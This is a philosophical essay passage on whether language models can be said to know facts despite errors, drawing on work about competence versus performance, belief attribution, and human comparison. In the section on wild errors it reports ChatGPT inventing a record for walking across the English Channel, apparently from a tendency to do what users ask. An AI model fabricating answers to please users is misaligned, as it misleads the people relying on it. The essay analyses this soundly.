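Hardly anyone disputes premise 2. Cappelen and Dever reject premise 1 because people sometimes get easy questions wrong for no reason anyone can find, and we don't conclude that they never knew the answer. Millière and Rathkopf's *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives reasons to reject premise 3 for many failures, because researchers tend to overlook obstacles that affect models but not people.

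Premise 5 extends the argument from particular facts to all facts. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, whom Cappelen and Dever quote, makes a similar claim about planning. He thinks models only retrieve roughly remembered text, even when the resulting plan works. Marcus could accept the argument up to step 4 but not step 6, because he grants that models have a lot of knowledge.

### When a failure leaves the ability intact

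In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished between speakers' competence in a language and their performance. A tired speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. Firestone (2020) argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that any comparison of people with machines needs the same distinction, because a machine may also fail for superficial reasons that prevent it from showing what it knows.

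Millière and Rathkopf restate the distinction without assuming that machines have knowledge. *Performance* is how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard for success on a task, and *competence* is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They describe three kinds of obstacle that can separate the two in language models:

- *Demands of the test.* A grammar test may ask a model which of two sentences is better and have it reply "1" or "2". A model can do badly at this and still give the grammatical sentence a higher probability, because passing judgment on sentences is a separate skill.
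- *Too little computation.* An experimental model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars "because the ___ were too big". After a few rounds of internal processing it favoured "jars". After more rounds it favoured "glow sticks", the right answer.
- *Interference.* Small models trained on clock arithmetic can develop a general method while memorised answers still get in its way. Their results on new problems improve once further training removes the memorised answers.

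Comparisons between models and people can be misleading when the two are tested under different conditions. One study found that people were better than models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

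The phrase "under ideal conditions" could excuse any failure, since a model's defenders can always suppose that something got in the way. Millière and Rathkopf respond that an obstacle must make performance measurably worse and be independent of the ability being tested. To test a claim about knowledge this way, the defender names the obstacle, removes it without supplying the answer, and checks whether the model then answers new questions correctly.

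If extra thinking helps a model recall what it has learned, it should help much less with facts the model cannot have learned. Suppose it corrected 60% of a model's errors about old events, but also 55% of its errors about events after its training ended. We would conclude that it mostly improved the model's guesses. But in WikiProfile, thinking corrected far more of the failures on facts that models had encoded than of the failures on other facts, so premise 3 is false for many of the failures on encoded facts.

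The model that filled the gap with "glow sticks" clearly passes this test, since the extra rounds of processing gave it no new information. GPT-3 does not pass when it fails to reverse facts about invented celebrities, because it recovered the missing names from a prompt that stated the fact, which is the information being tested. The defender can still say that GPT-3 had stored the fact in one direction, but cannot dismiss its inability to recall it in the other as a mere failure of performance.

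Researchers can also test whether a mistaken internal state caused the error. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how this would work for grammar. Suppose a model gives a singular subject a plural verb, and a probe finds that the model's activations mark the subject as plural. Researchers can then change only that part of the activations to "singular". If the model now produces the right verb, its grammatical rule was probably sound and it had misread the subject. If researchers found a sufficiently reliable probe for facts, they could use the same method to tell whether a model has a false belief or fails to use a true one.

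### Three accounts of belief and knowledge, applied to one fact

According to interpretationism, as Goldstein and Lederman define it (quoted in Smolin and Wilder), a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them.

If we assume that GPT-4 believes Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother and wants to answer correctly, we correctly predict its answer about his mother, but we also wrongly predict that it will name her son. How much this failure matters depends on how the model answers other questions. If it could also say how Cruise and Pfeiffer are related, and could correct someone who gave his mother another name, we would predict many more answers correctly than incorrectly, and an interpretationist could attribute the belief. If it succeeded with only one wording of one question, attributing the belief would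 let us predict nothing more than that the model produces this name after this question.

The definition can seem too generous, because we can also predict what a thermostat will do by assuming that it wants the room warm and believes it is cold. But language models do more that needs explaining. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out that models can introduce names for new things, such as parts of a picture they have just drawn with keyboard characters. A library can only pass on names that its authors chose. Lederman and Mahowald argue that beliefs and intentions explain this behaviour more easily than the details of how a model works.

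Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs in a language model, so they look for an internal representation that functions as belief. They propose four conditions, each of which a model can meet to varying degrees.

| Condition | What it requires | The fact about Cruise's mother |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs | Supported if it marks "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" as true |
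| Coherence | It roughly obeys logic and probability, and treats sentences with the same meaning alike | Supported if it also marks "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" as true |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works across different subjects | One fact cannot test this |
| Use | The model relies on it when producing text | Possibly met for the question about his mother, but not for the one about her son |

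A model that recalls the fact in only one direction could still meet the coherence condition. The sentence "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" contains Cruise's name, so a model that can name Cruise's mother has the information it needs to judge the sentence true. It fails only when it has to produce his name, which counts against its meeting the use condition. By these standards, GPT-4 would have something like a belief that it can use in some situations but not others.

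On the strictest account, knowledge requires reliable and flexible use. Calderon and colleagues take this view, counting a model as knowing a fact only if it answers correctly in both directions. By this definition, GPT-4 does not know who Cruise's mother is, even though it can name her. Millière and Rathkopf also make flexibility central to competence. They argue that a model with a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, because it could not handle new ones. The link from Cruise to Pfeiffer looks rather like an entry in such a table.

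This standard is severe when applied to people. A student may translate the French word *écureuil* as "squirrel" but be unable to think of the French for "squirrel". Most of us would say the student partly knows the word. An all-or-nothing definition is useful for counting facts in an experiment, but it excludes partial knowledge, a description that fits GPT-4's answers about Cruise well.

### The case against models that are often right

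Murray Shanahan's objection would apply even to a model that never made a mistake. In a 2022 paper that Herrmann and Levinstein quote, he wrote that a "bare-bones" language model "doesn't 'really' know anything", because all it does at a fundamental level is predict sequences. He meant the model by itself, not a larger system built around it. If he is right, we can reach step 6 of the argument without discussing errors.

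Herrmann and Levinstein reply that he confuses a system's goal with its means of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and we came to track the truth in some areas because it helped. Predicting text about the world could likewise lead a model to represent the world. Millière and Buckner call the mistake the "redescription fallacy", and add that chat training gives models aims besides predicting the next token.

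Researchers trained a small model, Othello-GPT, to predict moves in the board game Othello, using only lists of moves. With probes, they could read the position of the pieces from the model's activations. When they changed the activations to flip a piece, the model predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. It had therefore learned to represent and use the state of a game that it knew only through lists of moves, which counts against Shanahan. But later research suggests that the model works out the board with many local rules, some of which conflict, instead of one consistent procedure. This supports sceptics whose complaint is about coherence.

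David Manheim makes that complaint in *LLMs Don’t Have a Coherent Model of the World*. He accepts that models store information, and notes that GPT-2 gave the right author of *On the Origin of Species* a probability of 83.4%. But he argues that people who are wrong about the world are usually wrong in coherent ways and know when they are guessing, whereas a language model contains many partial models of the world and switches between them as the conversation changes, like an improvising actor changing character. When a reader asked whether he was denying that language models have any world model, Manheim replied that they do have one, but "it's a bunch of fragments".

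Manheim acknowledges that people also use different models for different purposes. A biologist thinking about hormones does not calculate the underlying physics. But Manheim thinks language models lack a reliable sense of which model to use and when. One of his examples is a question about the kinetic energy of a bludger, a flying ball from the Harry Potter books, which he takes to suggest that a language model has no clear boundary between fantasy and reality. The reader objected that GPT-3.5 had placed its answer in the Harry Potter universe, and that invented facts are better explained by chat training that rewards an attempt over "I don't know". The objection is fair for that example and for many hallucinations, but less convincing for contradictions between separate chats, such as forecasts whose probabilities do not add up, because the models were not inventing facts there.

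### The defence that people make mistakes too

Cappelen and Dever call it a fallacy to infer from poor performance that a system has no mind. Children contradict themselves and make things up, and adults have false and inconsistent beliefs, but both have beliefs. A critic therefore has to argue that models' errors are worse than ours in some way that matters.

Models' errors might be worse than people's because there are too many of them. Cappelen and Dever cite a test in which an early OpenAI model solved 1% of a set of block-stacking puzzles, while people solved 78%. They reply that a success rate depends on the choice of tasks. Adults do worse than children at some tasks, and language models do worse than children at some and better at others, so the critic needs a reason for using these tasks to decide whether models can plan. The model may also have failed because it lost track of the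 blocks, which we could test by having it write down the position of every block after each move.

Models' errors may also be too wild for the models to count as knowing. When Cappelen and Dever asked ChatGPT for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot, it replied that Dave Yeates had walked across at low tide in 1975, in about five hours. Asked immediately afterwards whether such a crossing was possible, it said no and explained why. They suggest that the model has a strong tendency to do what users ask, so it invents an answer when a question has no true one. The second reply supports this by showing that the model had the relevant facts. But it had failed to use them when first asked, so the explanation defends the claim that the model knew about the Channel, but not that its knowledge was coherent.

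Another possible objection is that language models make mistakes on questions that are too easy to get wrong. We forgive someone who adds two four-digit numbers incorrectly, but not someone who says that 1 + 1 is 3. Cappelen and Dever respond by comparing such mistakes to a visual illusion. The inside of a hollow mask looks like a face that sticks out, because human vision developed in a world where most objects bulge outwards, but we don't conclude that people cannot see. What counts as normal conditions for a language model depends on its training, so a question that is easy for us may be abnormal for the model.

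Blaming a model's errors on abnormal conditions could excuse any failure, unless we can say in advance which conditions are abnormal. If we call a question abnormal only because a model got it wrong, we haven't explained the error. Sometimes we can identify the conditions in advance. For example, McCoy and colleagues expected models to be worse at decoding rare ciphers than common ones, and they were.

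Cappelen and Dever offer a more useful way to decide what a failure shows, using the example of a safecracker who fails to open a safe. If we find that he can open mechanical and digital locks but not biometric ones, we should say he has that narrower ability, because we can then choose banks whose safes he can open. If his failures have no pattern, it may be more useful to say that he can open safes but sometimes fails.

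By this test, GPT-3 has the narrower kind of knowledge about the invented celebrities. "It can get from the name to the description but not back" predicts its answers almost perfectly. If it knew who composed "Abyssal Melodies" but sometimes slipped, it would occasionally have named the composer from the description, and it never did. The changing answers about Shearer's nationality are closer to knowing but sometimes slipping. If small details of wording change the answer and no rule predicts how, whether we credit the model with unreliable knowledge or with none depends on how often it is right.

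### Who holds the contradictory beliefs

Contradictory claims count against a believer only if that believer holds both. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) treats training text as the work of many authors with different beliefs and aims. A model that learns to continue all of it is not initially committed to any one set of beliefs. The context then narrows what kind of author could have written the text so far, and the model continues as that author would. A prompt in the style of an astrology column and another in the style of a physics textbook could therefore produce contradictory claims about the planets, just as two different authors would.

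Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, holds the beliefs that a language model seems to express. Keeling and Street (2026) call the person-like things that models simulate *characters*. They discuss Jonathan Birch's view that characters are projections in the user's mind. His reason is that several copies of a model may help produce a single conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, attributes "quasi-beliefs" to a virtual entity tied to one conversation and its memory, rather than to the model itself. Anthropic treats its assistant as a persona that the model takes on, and leaves open whether there is any agency outside that persona.

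If Chalmers is right, a model that calls Shearer British in one chat and American in another is like two people disagreeing rather than one person contradicting himself. The two replies about the English Channel are still a self-contradiction, because they came in the same conversation.

On this defence, however, the model as a whole holds neither the contradictory beliefs nor the true ones, so we can no longer say that it knows everything its characters get right. It would be more like a shared source that the characters draw on, some better than others. Smolin and Wilder reach a similar but milder conclusion. They think it is sometimes useful to distinguish the beliefs of one running instance from those of the underlying model, because a model's estimates change as it reasons.

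Not all contradictions look like disagreements between characters, either. An astrologer and a physicist would disagree about the planets, but it is hard to think of two characters who would disagree about where Harry Shearer was born. We could test this by specifying the same character in every prompt, which should reduce contradictions caused by switching characters but not those caused by weak recall.

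### How far human errors are similar

Before comparing models with people, we need to know how people actually perform. Cameron Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, warns against judging machines by an inflated idea of human ability, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation". Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, gives the example of expecting near-perfect grammar from models while ignoring people's slips. If we set aside people's errors from distraction or limited memory, we should set aside comparable errors in models, or else count both.

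Calderon and colleagues compare the way thinking improves a model's recall to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person is sure they know a name but cannot produce it. Extra effort can bring the name back. In both cases the information is stored but hard to reach. The comparison is weaker when recall fails, because a person usually notices that they can't recall the name, while a model often gives a different name without any sign of doubt. Chat training can change this behavior.

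Both people and models can recognise names they cannot recall. But some of Lin and colleagues' models could produce names they could not reliably pick out of four options, which has no obvious human counterpart.

People have some trouble reversing facts, too. Cappelen and Dever suggest that someone might keep a mental file on Tom Cruise that includes his mother's name, but no file on Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When asked about her, that person would fail to remember that she is his mother. They admit that only a study could show whether people do as badly as GPT-4. People seem unlikely to do as badly as GPT-3 did with the invented celebrities. Someone who had read 30 versions of a sentence about Uriah Hawthorne and "Abyssal Melodies" would surely think of his name at least occasionally when asked who composed it.

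In logic, people are influenced by whether they believe the conclusion, which psychologists call a content effect. Compare these two arguments:

- All roses are flowers. Some flowers are red. Therefore, some roses are red.
- All roses are flowers. Some flowers are daffodils. Therefore, some roses are daffodils.

When two arguments have the same invalid form, people are more likely to accept the one whose conclusion is true. Familiar content can mislead models in a similar way. Cappelen and Dever gave ChatGPT the old puzzle about a farmer who has to take a fox, a chicken and some grain across a river, but changed it so that everything fit in the boat. ChatGPT gave the usual solution with several crossings. When they told it to read carefully and not assume that it had seen the puzzle before, it put everything in the boat. A student who reads too quickly might make the same mistake and correct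 it after the same advice. But the advice was a strong hint, so this one success does not show that the model would usually notice such changes by itself.

Smolin and Wilder point out that human judgments also depend on how a question is framed, fail to match people's actions and violate the probability axioms. Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that people are coherent enough for talk of their beliefs to be useful, and propose the same standard for models. This is a good reply to anyone who demands perfect coherence, but it doesn't specify how much coherence is enough. A model whose answers vary widely between chats could fall below a standard that most people meet.

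These similarities weaken premise 1, because they show that a system can know things and still make these kinds of errors. They don't show that models know anything. We have plenty of other evidence that people have knowledge, and two systems can make the same mistake for different reasons.

Letter counting and long addition show the clearest difference between people and language models. An adult who can do advanced mathematics can almost always do these simpler tasks too, but a language model may fail at them, so we have to test them separately.
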